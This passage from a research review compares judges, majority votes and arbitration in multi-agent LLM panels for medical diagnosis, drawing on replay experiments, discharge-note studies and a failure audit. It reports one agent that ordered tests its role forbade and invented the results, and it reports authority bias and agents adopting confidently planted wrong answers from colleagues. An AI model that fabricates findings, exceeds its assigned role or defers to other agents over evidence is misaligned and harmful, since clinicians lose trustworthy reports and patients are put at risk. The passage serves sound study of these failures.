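| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3.5-122B | 26.30 | 23.00 | 28.06 |
| HealthBench-Hard, MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.84 | 16.92 | 24.46 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GLM-4.7-Flash | 32.90 | 34.84 | 37.42 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3.5-122B | 50.97 | 50.32 | 54.19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.19 | 58.06 | 60.00 |

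Summaries did worst on the health questions with all three models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss of detail and coherence, which lowers scores when answers have to be thorough. A diagnosis is closer to the short answers of Humanity's Last Exam, where summaries did about as well as final answers or slightly better. Those results come from 155 questions, so a gap of two percentage points is only about three questions.

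Searching the full records gave the best score in every row. It added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising added 41% because a summariser has to read every record from start to finish. These records were long, with up to 100 web searches and other tool calls each. A diagnostic panel usually produces a few rationales of moderate length, which a current model can read in full, so the panel's builder has less reason to summarise them.

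The evidence for summaries is more favorable in mathematics. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had a model pick the best of several solutions to competition problems. In their initial experiments, complete reasoning traces gave no significant benefit over summaries, so they used summaries throughout. Their summaries had to include any backtracking and self-checking, which a diagnostic summary could easily omit.

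*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) shows that a short summary can work about as well as a full reasoning trace if it contains the right facts. On general questions that require combining several facts, the summary came within 1.5 percentage points of the full trace on one test and beat it by 2.2 to 2.7 points on another. However, the researchers built the summaries from sentences already known to support the correct answer. A summariser in a clinic wouldn't have that help. In the adrenal case, it would have to recognise that the potassium matters before anyone had settled the diagnosis.

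### Findings lost between agents

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much can go wrong when one agent depends on what another passes on. The researchers used 2,400 real cases of patients with abdominal pain from appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation or diverticulitis. They divided the work into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory values and naming the disease. They used half of the cases to find the best model for each task, then combined those three models into one system.

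On 1,190 other cases, this system of best components was right 67.7% of the time. The top multi-agent system reached 77.4%, and the best single model 75.6%. Choosing the top system by its score on those same cases slightly overstates its accuracy, but the system of best components would compare poorly regardless of that choice, because it beat only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the diagnosis, had been right in 78.0% of the development cases when it ordered its own tests. In the combined system, GPT-4o ordered the tests and sometimes stopped before getting essential information, such as a scan in a case of pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and invented the results. This happened in 13.87% of cases, compared with 0.42% for the top system. Of the 174 cases that only the top system got right, 81 involved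 invented results and another 63 involved too little information.

Bedi and colleagues attribute the failure to poor compatibility between models that communicate differently. The way they chose the test-ordering agent probably also contributed. They picked the model that covered the most recommended types of test per test ordered, a measure that favors ordering fewer tests and had no significant correlation with diagnostic accuracy. The top system also combined two companies' models, with Gemini ordering and interpreting the tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis, so mixing models was not enough to cause the failure.

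This system was a chain of agents with different tasks, and it had no judge choosing among rival diagnoses. But a judge working from a summary depends, as Gemini did, on another agent to pass on the findings. If the summary leaves out the potassium result, the judge may ignore potassium or assume it was normal. Giving the judge the original chart and letting it report that a result is missing reduces both risks.

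## Judge and majority vote compared on the same cases

Builders need to know whether a judge picks the right diagnosis more often than a majority vote on the same answers. Most comparisons cannot show this, because the system with the judge and the system with the vote each generate their own answers. If the system with the judge scores higher, the reason may be that its agents proposed the right diagnosis more often.

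A fairer test, called a replay, stores the agents' answers and applies each rule to the same set. Because the agents do not run again, any difference in accuracy must come from the rule. A replay does not measure any effect of discussion, since the stored answers cannot change.

### The replay of 81,390 pools

Ji and colleagues ran a replay on 16,278 multiple-choice questions, with five pools of eight candidates for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash again wrote and ranked the candidates. The ranking call included the candidates' rationales but not the options they had selected. A program then applied several rules to the same pools.

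| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate chosen at random | 42.53% |
| First candidate in a shuffled ranking | 42.47% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82–70.95% |

The judge's first choice beat the majority vote by 5.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.85 to 5.59). Shuffling the judge's ranking removed the whole advantage, so the advantage came from how the judge ordered the candidates.

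The judge's gain was smallest on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, at 4.3 points. It was 7.9 points on MedXpertQA, the only medical set, and 10.6 points on MuSR, a set of puzzles.

The judge's 7.9-point gain is surprising, because the open committee and the evidence board gained only about one point over a vote on the same medical questions with the same model. Differences in the candidate answers probably explain much of the gap. The replay used a temperature of 1 and prompts that encouraged different answers, while the other two protocols used near-identical agents, so the replay's pools probably contained more outvoted correct answers for a judge to find. The judge's task was also simpler, since it only ranked eight separate rationales. A judge should therefore add less to a panel of near-identical agents.

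### Where the judge gains and where it loses

Ji and colleagues also grouped the questions by how often DeepSeek answered them correctly across all its attempts.

| Share of right answers | Questions | Judge's first choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.02 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.87 points |
| Above 62.5% but below 100% | about 3,240 | −3.22 points |

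(The last count comes from subtraction. On the remaining 363 questions, all the attempts were right or all were wrong, so the rule made no difference.)

The judge helped most in the middle group, where right answers are common enough to appear in most pools but often lose the vote. It did harm in the last group because the vote was already reliable. If six of eight candidates are right, the vote is right regardless of the other two, but a judge that reports only its first choice will be wrong if one of those two has the most persuasive rationale.

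The method with the better average still did worse on many questions. When right answers were present but in the minority, the judge's first choice did better than the vote on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. When at least half of the attempts were right, the vote did better on 17.6% of questions and the judge on 8.7%, and the rest were tied.

Based on these results, replacing the vote with a judge could lower accuracy for a panel that handles mostly routine cases and raise it for one that receives difficult referrals. A builder can measure a panel's accuracy on past cases like those it will handle.

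### How a weak judge can beat a vote

The judge beat the vote by six points in the lowest group, even though that group includes the questions on which the judge's rank AUC was worse than chance. It did so because the vote was almost always wrong in that group.

Suppose one of eight candidates is right, four share one wrong answer and three share another. The vote will always be wrong. A judge that ranks the candidates at random will put the right one first in 12.5% of such pools, and a judge slightly worse than chance would still find it occasionally.

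In a pool with six right candidates, however, the same random judge would be correct 75% of the time, while a vote would always be correct. Over the whole replay, a random choice scored about 21 points below the vote. A judge that replaces every vote must therefore be skilled enough to correct more errors on hard cases than it adds on easy ones.

In pools of six candidates with exactly one right, the DeepSeek judge's first choice was 40.1 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote. The judge therefore found the right answer in at least 40% of these pools, compared with 17% for a random choice. In pools of six with two or more right candidates, the vote was 4.0 points more accurate than the judge.

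### From two candidates to sixteen

Ji and colleagues found that the judge's advantage shrank as the pool of candidates grew from 2 to 16. They used up to 11,241 questions, and DeepSeek again both wrote and ranked the candidates.

| Candidates | Judge's first choice compared with the vote (95% confidence interval) | Judging cost per 1,000 extra right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +13.52 points (12.75 to 14.27) | $0.10 |
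| 14 | +0.75 points (−0.05 to 1.55) | $6.28 |
| 16 | −0.34 points (−1.15 to 0.44) | no gain to pay for |

Two candidates either agree or tie, so a vote that breaks ties at random is no better than asking one agent. A judge can compare the two arguments. As the pool grows, right answers have more chances to accumulate and win the vote, while the judge has more wrong rationales to reject. The judge was still clearly better than the vote at 12 candidates, but there was no detectable difference at 14 or 16.

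Ties do not explain why voting was weak in the other small pools. Odd-sized pools had fewer ties than even-sized ones, but their accuracy was within 0.39 points of the accuracy predicted from the neighboring even sizes. Diagnostic panels usually have three to five agents, which is within the range where the judge helped most.

The table shows the extra money spent on judging per 1,000 extra right answers. This cost stayed at or below $0.39 for pools of up to six candidates. These sums are implausibly small, since they imply that DeepSeek ranked some 11,000 pairs of candidates for about 15 cents. Ji and colleagues estimated the tokens from the length of the stored prompts and replies, which seems to leave out the judge's internal reasoning. They also assumed a large discount on 90% of the input. The trend is more informative than the prices. An extra right answer cost about 60 times as much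 with 14 candidates as with two.

Whether the judge's gain over the vote disappears at 16 candidates also depends on which model writes them. When Mimo v2.5 wrote the candidates with its internal reasoning turned off, a vote of 16 was right 20.28% of the time, while the first choice of DeepSeek, the judge, was right 57.73% of the time. With Mimo's reasoning turned on, the vote was right on 61.83% of the same questions and the judge on 64.79%. A strong judge can therefore add a lot to a large panel of weak agents.

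### Prompts that steered the answers

The prompts used in the replay may have put the majority vote at a disadvantage. To get varied rationales, Ji and colleagues asked the model to consider one named answer option in each prompt, rotating through A, B, C and so on. The model could choose another option if it could not defend the named one.

A model that follows the suggestion in its prompt votes for whichever option the prompt names. On a question with ten options, only about one prompt in ten names the right one, so steering can take votes away from the right answer. It can also help the majority vote by spreading wrong votes over several options instead of letting them cluster on one. Ji and colleagues did not repeat the replay with neutral prompts, so the net effect is unknown.

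The results for Mimo without reasoning suggest that the handicap can be large. A model that answers without thinking is probably more likely to accept a suggested option, which would explain why the majority of 16 votes was so often wrong. The judge in that test may have been reading arguments for most of the options and effectively solving the question itself. The 37-point gain under those conditions is weak evidence of how much a judge would help a panel whose agents answer freely.

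### Combining votes with the judge's ranking

The most accurate rules in the replay used both sources of information. Each candidate gets the weight

(k − i)^t

where k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's place in the judge's ranking, counted from zero, and t sets the judge's influence. The program adds up the weights behind each answer and reports the answer with the highest total. In a pool of five, the weights from first place to last are 5^t, 4^t, 3^t, 2^t and 1^t.

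In the adrenal case, suppose the judge ranks the five candidates A, B, B, A, B, where A is adrenal insufficiency and B is chronic gastroenteritis.

| t | Total for A | Total for B | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | B |
| 1 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | B |
| 2 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 | A |
| 3 | 125 + 8 = 133 | 64 + 27 + 1 = 92 | A |

At t = 0 every candidate has the same weight, so the rule is an ordinary majority vote. The correct minority wins at t = 2 and above. The case is close enough for the indexing to matter, because if the ranks started at one, the weights at t = 1 would be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the two answers would tie at five each.

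The combined rule can also correct the judge. Suppose the right answer is A and the judge ranks the candidates B, A, A, A, B, so its first choice is wrong. At t = 2, the three A candidates total 16 + 9 + 4 = 29 and the two B candidates total 25 + 1 = 26, so A wins. Corrections like this may explain why the combined rules with t between 2 and 4 scored almost two points above the judge's first choice alone.

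A higher t gives more weight to the judge's first choice. In a pool of eight, the first choice outweighs the other seven candidates combined at t = 5, by 32,768 to 29,008, so the rule always reports it. A pool of five reaches that point at t = 3, where the first choice has a weight of 125 and the other four total 64 + 27 + 8 + 1 = 100. A five-agent panel therefore has only two whole-number settings that combine the two sources, t = 1 and t = 2, and its builder cannot copy a setting of 3 or 4 from the replay.

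The best setting also varied by benchmark and by model pair. For instance, stronger judge influence gave the largest gains when Mimo wrote the candidates without reasoning. Ji and colleagues recommend using held-out cases to choose among a few settings.

### Peer scores on medical exams

A smaller medical comparison also favored judging over voting. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, five small models answered exam questions, and every model scored all five responses from 0 to 5. The system reported the answer with the highest combined score. The researchers stored the responses before scoring, so the vote and the peer scores were based on the same answers.

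| Test | Best single model | Vote of five | Peer scores of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.0% | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| HeadQA (Spanish health professions exams) | 83.6% | 81.2% | 85.3% |
| PubMedQA | 75.4% | 73.2% | 77.4% |

The majority vote did worse than the best single model on every test, and peer scoring did better than that model. However, the panel was unusually uneven. One model answered only 31.0% of the MedQA questions correctly, and its vote counted as much as the best model's.

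Peer scoring can reduce a weak model's influence by giving its rationales low marks, and the models' average scores tracked their accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.91, though over just five models). Much of the gain may therefore come from identifying the strong models. A builder could also do this from past accuracy and weight the votes accordingly, which would require less computation, but the study did not test that approach. Peer scoring required 30 model calls per question, five to answer and 25 to review, compared with five for the vote.

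Self-preference does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers excluded each model's score for its own response, the average over the three tests fell only from 81.4% to 81.0%.

### When judges overturn right majorities

Other experiments were less favorable to judges. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions on science, mathematics and common sense. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those. GPT-4o then read each debate and ruled on the answer.

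The judge sided with 70 of the 175 dissenters that were right, but it also wrongly overruled the majority 94 times. It therefore got 24 fewer questions right than the majority vote, which lowered accuracy over the whole set by 1.37 percentage points. A judge improves on the vote only if more than half of its reversals are right, and here 42.7% were.

He and colleagues may slightly overstate the loss, because they treat the majority as right whenever the dissenter was wrong. In some splits both sides may have been wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another does not add to the loss.

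The timing of the vote may partly explain why these results differ from the replay. These agents had already read one another's arguments twice, so the discussion had probably settled many of the easier disputes. The remaining dissents were right only about a quarter of the time, so there were many correct majorities that the judge could wrongly overturn. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer judge might do better.

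He and colleagues did better with a small trained classifier. It estimates from 22 features of the debate whether the dissenter is right, instead of ruling on the question itself. The most useful features were counts of how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning. The classifier made 39 correct reversals and nine wrong ones, a gain of 1.71 points.

That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test using the same results that produced it. With one threshold for all the tests, the best gain was 1.08 points. The classifier must also be trained on past debates with known answers.

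Eight of its features are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, such as whether the majority's reasoning has a gap. Removing them reduced the gain to 1.43 points. A judge's opinion can therefore be useful as one piece of evidence even when its verdicts do harm. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* instead merges repeated reasoning, so that copies of one argument count once, and then checks only the points where the agents' arguments diverge.

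Accuracy alone can also hide why a judge sides with a dissenter. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested decisions in fields such as aviation and emergency management, where three specialist agents recommend cooperating with a request, refusing it or passing it to a higher authority. When the specialists disagreed, a final agent beat an equal-weight vote on their recommendations by 0.99 to 42.29 points across all eight models tested.

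But some models favored one kind of recommendation. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone specialist 69.8% of the time when that specialist recommended passing the request upward, but only 0.2% of the time when it recommended cooperating. A diagnostic judge might have a similar leaning, for example toward the more alarming of two diseases.

### Vote and judge on hospital discharge notes

Exam questions have one right option, but hospital patients often have several diagnoses. Lu and colleagues compared a majority vote and a judge on 2,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. They kept notes with at most three final diagnoses and masked the passages that revealed them. Each system had to select every correct diagnosis from a list of 6 options if the patient had one diagnosis, 8 if the patient had two, and 12 if the patient had three.

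The wrong options came from other patients' notes, and some were easy to reject. For example, one list included vestibular migraine for an unresponsive patient with bleeding around the brain. The task is therefore easier than telling apart diseases that closely resemble each other.

| Model | Rule | F1 | Perfect diagnosis sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Vote | 85.84 | 66.55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Judge | 83.13 | 57.40% |
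| GPT-OSS-20B | Vote | 74.00 | 58.60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Judge | 75.98 | 47.92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Vote | 78.17 | 58.05% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Judge | 82.22 | 56.15% |

The vote produced more perfect sets with all three models, but the judge had the higher F1 with GPT-OSS and Gemma. The two measures can disagree because F1 gives partial credit. For a single patient,

F1 = 2 × correct diagnoses selected / (diagnoses selected + diagnoses the patient has)

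Suppose ten patients have one diagnosis each. One system selects only the right diagnosis for six of them and nothing for the other four, so it has 60% perfect sets and an average F1 of 60. Another system selects the right diagnosis for all ten but adds a wrong one for five. Those five patients each have an F1 of 67 (2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67), so the system has 50% perfect sets but an average F1 of 83.

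The vote may have been more cautious than the judge, since its agents were prompted to remove a diagnosis if the evidence for it was absent or weak. Whether caution is preferable depends on the use, because an extra diagnosis can lead to needless treatment and a missed one can leave a disease untreated.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the two rules than a replay, because Lu and colleagues do not say whether the vote and the judge worked from the same candidate answers, and the prompts differed. A second voting baseline suggests how much the prompts may matter. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten samples, produced 45.05% perfect sets with Llama, compared with 44.25% for a single agent and 66.55% for the other vote.

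All the calls used a temperature of 0, and the agents in the better vote had identical instructions apart from a number, so their answers can hardly have varied much. The better vote's advantage probably comes mainly from its prompt, which required the agents to decide whether to keep or remove each diagnosis on the list. The two voting baselines differ by more than 21 points, which is larger than any gap between the vote and the judge.

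### CAMP and arbitration only on conflict

Lu and colleagues built CAMP (Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel) to use a judge only where the specialists contradict one another. An attending physician agent reads the note, makes an initial decision on every diagnosis, recruits three specialists for that patient and tells each one which evidence to examine. For a patient with an unsteady gait who had been drinking, it chose a neurologist, a vascular surgeon and an addiction specialist.

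Each specialist supports its keep, refuse or neutral votes with a quotation from the note, a confidence score and a rationale. The neutral vote is for diagnoses outside the specialist's field. The addiction specialist, for example, stayed neutral on a narrowed neck artery. With three specialists, the rules work as follows:

| Votes on a diagnosis | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Two or three keep, none refuse | Accepts it |
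| Two or three refuse, none keep | Rejects it |
| Two or three neutral, no conflict | Uses the attending physician's initial decision |
| At least one keep and one refuse | Asks the attending physician to arbitrate |

Two votes to keep and one to refuse would settle an ordinary vote, but CAMP treats the split as a conflict, so the attending physician can overrule the majority.

In one of the published cases, the attending physician agent overruled the majority and was correct. Two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no signs of illness in the rest of the body and the scan showed no abscess or mass. The infectious disease specialist supported it because the breast was red and swollen. The attending physician agent accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that early mastitis might not yet have caused an abscess or fever.

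In two other published conflicts, the attending physician correctly sided with the majority, so a vote would have given the same answer. Lu and colleagues do not report how often arbitration overruled a majority across the 2,000 notes, or how often it was right to do so. The mastitis case shows that arbitration can correct a wrong majority, but not that it does so more often than it overrules a correct one.

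| Model | CAMP: F1 | CAMP: perfect sets | Strongest other system: F1 | Same system: perfect sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.50 | 67.10% | 85.84 (vote) | 66.55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.20 | 63.15% | 76.54 (single agent with step-by-step reasoning) | 60.50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.10 | 64.20% | 85.56 (devil's advocate) | 65.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.31 | 75.65% | 89.95 (single agent) | 74.65% |

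CAMP came first with three of the four models. With Gemma it came third on both measures, behind the devil's advocate and MedAgents. MedAgents is a panel with fixed medical roles whose agents can revise their votes after reading one another's. Lu and colleagues tested only CAMP and a single agent on GPT-5.4 because of the cost, so it is unclear whether a vote would have done as well as CAMP with a strong model.

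Several of these leads are small. CAMP's lead over the vote in perfect sets with Llama is 11 notes out of 2,000, and its lead over the single GPT-5.4 agent is 20 notes. Without confidence intervals, either could be due to chance. The gain with GPT-OSS is more than five points of F1, which is harder to attribute to chance. CAMP also changes which specialists take part, how they vote and who resolves conflicts, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of arbitration.

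Arbitrating only on conflict saves CAMP some computation, but it still uses far more than the vote. With Llama, it used 15,458 tokens per note, compared with 17,249 for the judge baseline and 6,252 for the vote. In a test on 200 notes, F1 rose from 64.84 with one specialist to 68.97 with three, then stayed between 67 and 69 with four to seven. Those scores are far below the 87.50 on the full set, and Lu and colleagues do not explain the gap.

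A comparison in a related medical task comes closer to isolating the effect of arbitration. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for errors in clinical notes. Two agents separately decide whether a note contains an error. If they disagree, a third reads the note along with both agents' reasoning and confidence scores, then decides. The system uses the same procedure to find the sentence with the error.

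| Model | Task | Voting | Arbitration | Share of predictions that needed arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Detecting an error | 69.3% | 71.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Detecting an error | 65.3% | 69.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Finding the sentence | 55.7% | 60.9% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Finding the sentence | 47.4% | 53.5% | 37.8% |

The gains in detection are modest overall, but the disputed notes are a small share of the total. If the agents disagreed equally often under both rules, arbitration improved accuracy on the disputed notes by about 17 points with Gemini (2.0 / 0.116) and 21 points with GPT-4o-mini (4.2 / 0.202). When two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a random choice between them would be right half of the time. If the voting baseline did no better than that, the arbitrator was right on about 67% of the disputed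 notes with Gemini and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. Choosing between two rival diagnoses is harder, because both can be wrong.

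## How one agent's error becomes the panel's answer

Two panels with the same average accuracy can differ in how easily one agent's mistake reaches the final answer. Suppose five agents choose between two diagnoses. The first agent switches from the right answer to the wrong one, and the other four are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. In a majority vote, the switch changes the result only if the other four split two to two, which has the probability

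6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.265

The vote is right 91.6% of the time when the first agent is right and 65.2% of the time when that agent is wrong. The first agent's mistake makes no difference in almost three out of four cases.

If a judge agent follows the first agent with probability w and otherwise ignores it, the first agent's mistake changes the final answer with probability w. For a judge that picks one of the five agents at random, w is 20%, slightly below the 26.5% for a majority vote, but the judge is no more accurate than a single agent. A judge that sides with one agent in 60% of cases, because that agent has a specialist title or runs on the same model as the judge, passes on 60% of that agent's mistakes.

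A majority vote no longer protects against the first agent's error if the other agents copy it. Suppose each of them reads the first agent's answer, copies it with a fixed probability, and otherwise answers independently.

| Chance that each colleague copies | How often the first agent's switch changes the vote |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5% |
| 25% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 86.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even occasional copying more than doubles the risk, so it matters how often real panels copy and defer.

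### The MedAgentAudit study

Zhu and colleagues studied this in MedAgentAudit, the audit of six medical designs mentioned earlier. Two of the six are the Multi-Agent Conversation system (MAC) and MedAgents. In a third, ColaCare, doctor agents analyse a case, a "meta-agent" combines their views and the doctor agents review the result. HealthcareAgent passes one preliminary analysis to reviewers that check for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. MDAgents sends simple cases to a single agent and harder ones to a team. In ReConcile, agents discuss the case and then vote, with each vote weighted by the agent's confidence.

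Each of the six systems answered 100 questions from each of six sets. Three sets used text (MedQA, MedXpertQA and PubMedQA), and three asked about images (pathology pictures in PathVQA, scans and X-rays in VQA-RAD and SLAKE). The researchers repeated every test with four language models, using one model for all the roles within a run. This made 14,400 runs, but only 600 different questions.

The panels were hardly more accurate than single models. Adding up the published counts gives an accuracy of 73.7% for the single models and 70.2% to 74.3% for the six panel systems. Across the 144 combinations of system, model and question set, the panel did better than the single model in 57, worse in 70 and equally well in 17. Many of these differences are only a few questions out of 100.

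To find out what happened inside the panels, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 records of agents working on cases. GPT-5.2 labeled the failures in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types. The experts then read 360 more records and found no new type. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, audited the 14,400 runs, checking for each type at fixed points without affecting the panel's work.

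| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Reporting findings that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Ignoring or misreading the type of data supplied, such as an image | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Repeating first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Not using the specialist knowledge of the assigned role | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Assigning a specialty that does not fit the case | 22.71% |
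| Discussion | Leaving contradictory claims unresolved | 9.33% |
| Final answer | Authority bias | 28.76% |
| Final answer | Changing the answer between rounds without new information | 18.53% |
| Final answer | Overlooking contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| Final answer | Suppressing a correct minority | 5.11% |

The percentages have different denominators because not every system has every step. MDAgents, for example, used more than one agent in only 476 of its 2,395 valid runs, and the audit left out the rest.

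The researchers checked the auditor on 40 steps for each type of failure, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three clinical experts judged each step by majority vote, without seeing the auditor's verdict. The experts confirmed 152 of the 200 flags, so about one in four was wrong, and they found six failures among the 200 unflagged steps.

The experts confirmed 13 of 20 flags for authority bias and 14 of 20 for suppression of a correct minority. Applying these shares to the rates in the table would lower authority bias to about 19% of cases and minority suppression to about 3.6%, though this correction is rough because it rests on so few flags. The auditor may also have missed some failures. The experts found none in the 20 unflagged steps they checked for each type, but up to about 14% of unflagged steps could still plausibly contain one. Because minority suppression is so rare,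 missed cases could outnumber the false alarms.

### A misread image and a unanimous answer

One pathology case from the audit shows how an error can spread before any agent gives a wrong answer. An agent chose the right option at first, but it mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a view of an operation. Later discussion built on that description, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong option. Checking the agent's first answer would not have caught the error, which was in its description of the image.

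Unsupported findings occurred mainly on image questions, affecting 36.1% of cases on VQA-RAD compared with about 3.5% on MedQA and PubMedQA. The rate on image questions also differed by model, at 8.35% with Gemini-3-Flash and 58.05% with the small model Qwen-3VL.

Text cases may be safer than images because an agent can reread the case as easily as it reads a colleague's message. With an image, later agents may respond to the first written description instead of the picture. Zhu and colleagues call this "evidentiary drift", in which an unsupported finding becomes more plausible each time another agent reuses it. A summary can make the problem worse by dropping the details that would expose the mistake.

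The wrong mix of specialists can also leave an error unchallenged. MedAgents recruits its experts separately for each case, and for a slide of cervical tissue it chose experts in radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but not pathology. On PathVQA, the auditor found this kind of mismatch in 78.69% of cases where a system chose its own specialists.

### Repetition in place of checking

Other agents can stop an error only if they look at the evidence again. The audit found that at least one agent repeated its first view at some step in 98.42% of the cases where agents had a chance to revise. Counting cases this way almost guarantees a high figure. Measured step by step, the rate was 86.89%.

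One example involved a study comparing ultrasound with anatomical landmarks for guiding a procedure. Ultrasound helped the 52 patients whose neck veins did not visibly widen with breathing but made no difference for the other 188, so the right answer was "maybe". In its first discussion, the panel treated the benefit in the smaller group as if it applied to everyone. The agent acting as radiology reviewer then kept repeating this reading instead of going back to the numbers.

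Repetition is harmless if the first view is right. On MedQA, agents repeated themselves in 99.02% of cases, yet the panels that used the three stronger models answered 90% to 95% of the questions correctly. But a repeated view should not count as a second opinion, because by the opening calculation, five agents that repeat one reading of an image provide little more protection than one.

Reviews do sometimes add something to the discussion. In another case, the panel discussed a study in which a breathing tube went into the esophagus instead of the airway in two of 30 attempts. A reviewer objected that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss the two failures, and the objection changed the discussion.

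### Authority bias

Authority bias means accepting a claim because of the role of the agent that made it, without checking the case. In the audit's main example, a panel read a CT scan of the pelvis. In the second round, two specialists kept answer A, but the agent combining the panel's views followed the agent labeled "Radiology" and reported B. This counts as authority bias whichever answer is right, because the combining agent relied on the label instead of checking the scan.

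One model played every role in these panels, so the "Radiology" agent could see no more in a CT scan than the other agents could. Its title is therefore weak evidence that it is right, even though a human radiologist's opinion on a scan would normally deserve extra weight.

Authority bias affected 28.76% of cases overall, with rates of 41% to 48% on the image sets and below 25% on the text sets. Specialist titles cannot explain all of it, because MAC gives all its doctor agents the same general role and the auditor still flagged authority bias in 25.18% of its cases. The audit's definition also covers favoring longer answers with more jargon, and some flags may mean only that a supervisor accepted a statement without checking it.

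The rate also rose with each round. The auditor flagged authority bias in 35.30% of synthesis steps, in which one agent combines the others' views, in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. The rise may not mean that discussion increases deference, because the later rounds contain only the disputed cases, which are probably harder. Most panels agree early and stop, so the audit covered 4,802 synthesis steps in the first round, 310 in the second and only 96 in the third.

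That selection alone could produce the jump from the first round to the second. If the 310 cases that reached a second round had a rate of 63% from the start, and all the other cases averaged 33%, the first-round average would still be 35%. The rate may therefore not have risen in any single case. A fair test would follow the same disputed cases from round to round.

Authority bias does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer, since the agent with the impressive title may be right. HealthcareAgent had the lowest rate of authority bias (10.61%) but also the lowest accuracy of the six systems. MedAgents had the highest rate (49.44%) and was about as accurate as a single model. On the image questions, the auditor flagged authority bias in 64.39% of cases with GLM-4.6V and 22.64% with GPT-5.2, but the two models had similar accuracies of 79.0% and 80.2%, pooled across the five systems audited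 for this failure.

These comparisons are crude because the systems and models differ in many other ways, but they suggest treating authority bias as a missing safeguard rather than a measure of how many errors occur. A judge that defers to an agent because of its title will pass on that agent's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

### Suppression of a correct minority

Minority suppression is more directly harmful because, by definition, at least one agent had the right answer and the panel reported a wrong one. In one case, a radiology agent correctly described the brain's ventricles (its fluid-filled spaces) as enlarged. Two other agents described them as normal, and the agent combining the three views kept the majority's answer.

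In the pelvic case, the radiology agent's label outweighed two opposing votes, while in the brain case two agents outvoted the radiology agent. A rule of always trusting the radiology agent would have corrected the brain panel's error but repeated the pelvic panel's. Checking the image is the only approach that addresses both problems.

The auditor found minority suppression in 5.11% of cases. The rate was just under 4% at the first round's synthesis and decision steps, and 17% to 19% at those steps in the second and third rounds. Selection affects these rates even more than it affects those for authority bias, because a panel that agrees from the start has no minority to suppress. Most of those panels finish in the first round, which lowers that round's rate.

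The overall rate is also low because it includes every audited case, even those in which no agent had the right answer. This explains the apparent conflict with Ji and colleagues' result on MedXpertQA, where the open committee kept a wrong leading answer 73.25% of the time. That percentage includes only questions on which a correct minority existed. A panel can suppress most of its correct minorities and still have a low overall rate if those minorities are rare.

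*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites an earlier account of the audit, covering 3,600 cases, in which correct minorities were suppressed in 24% to 38% of cases. The current version's figure of 5.11% comes from a larger set of runs. The gap could come from different denominators or from different ways of defining or detecting suppression.

### Experiments with planted wrong answers

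An audit can show that agents agree, but not whether one of them changed its answer because of the others. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi et al., 2026) tested this directly by giving an agent a medical question alone, and then again with messages from scripted colleagues that always gave the same wrong answer. All the tested agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite.

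| Test | How often the agent gave the planted wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One colleague, answer only | 0 of 20 |
| Two colleagues, same answer only | 15 of 40 |
| Hedged wording | 14% of 100 |
| Confident wording | 42% of 100 |

In the text tests, the researchers always planted an answer that the agent had not chosen by itself, so if the agent then gave that answer, this suggests it was influenced. Confidence made a large difference even when the answer and its source stayed the same, so an agent that states its mistakes firmly is more dangerous to a panel than one that expresses doubt.

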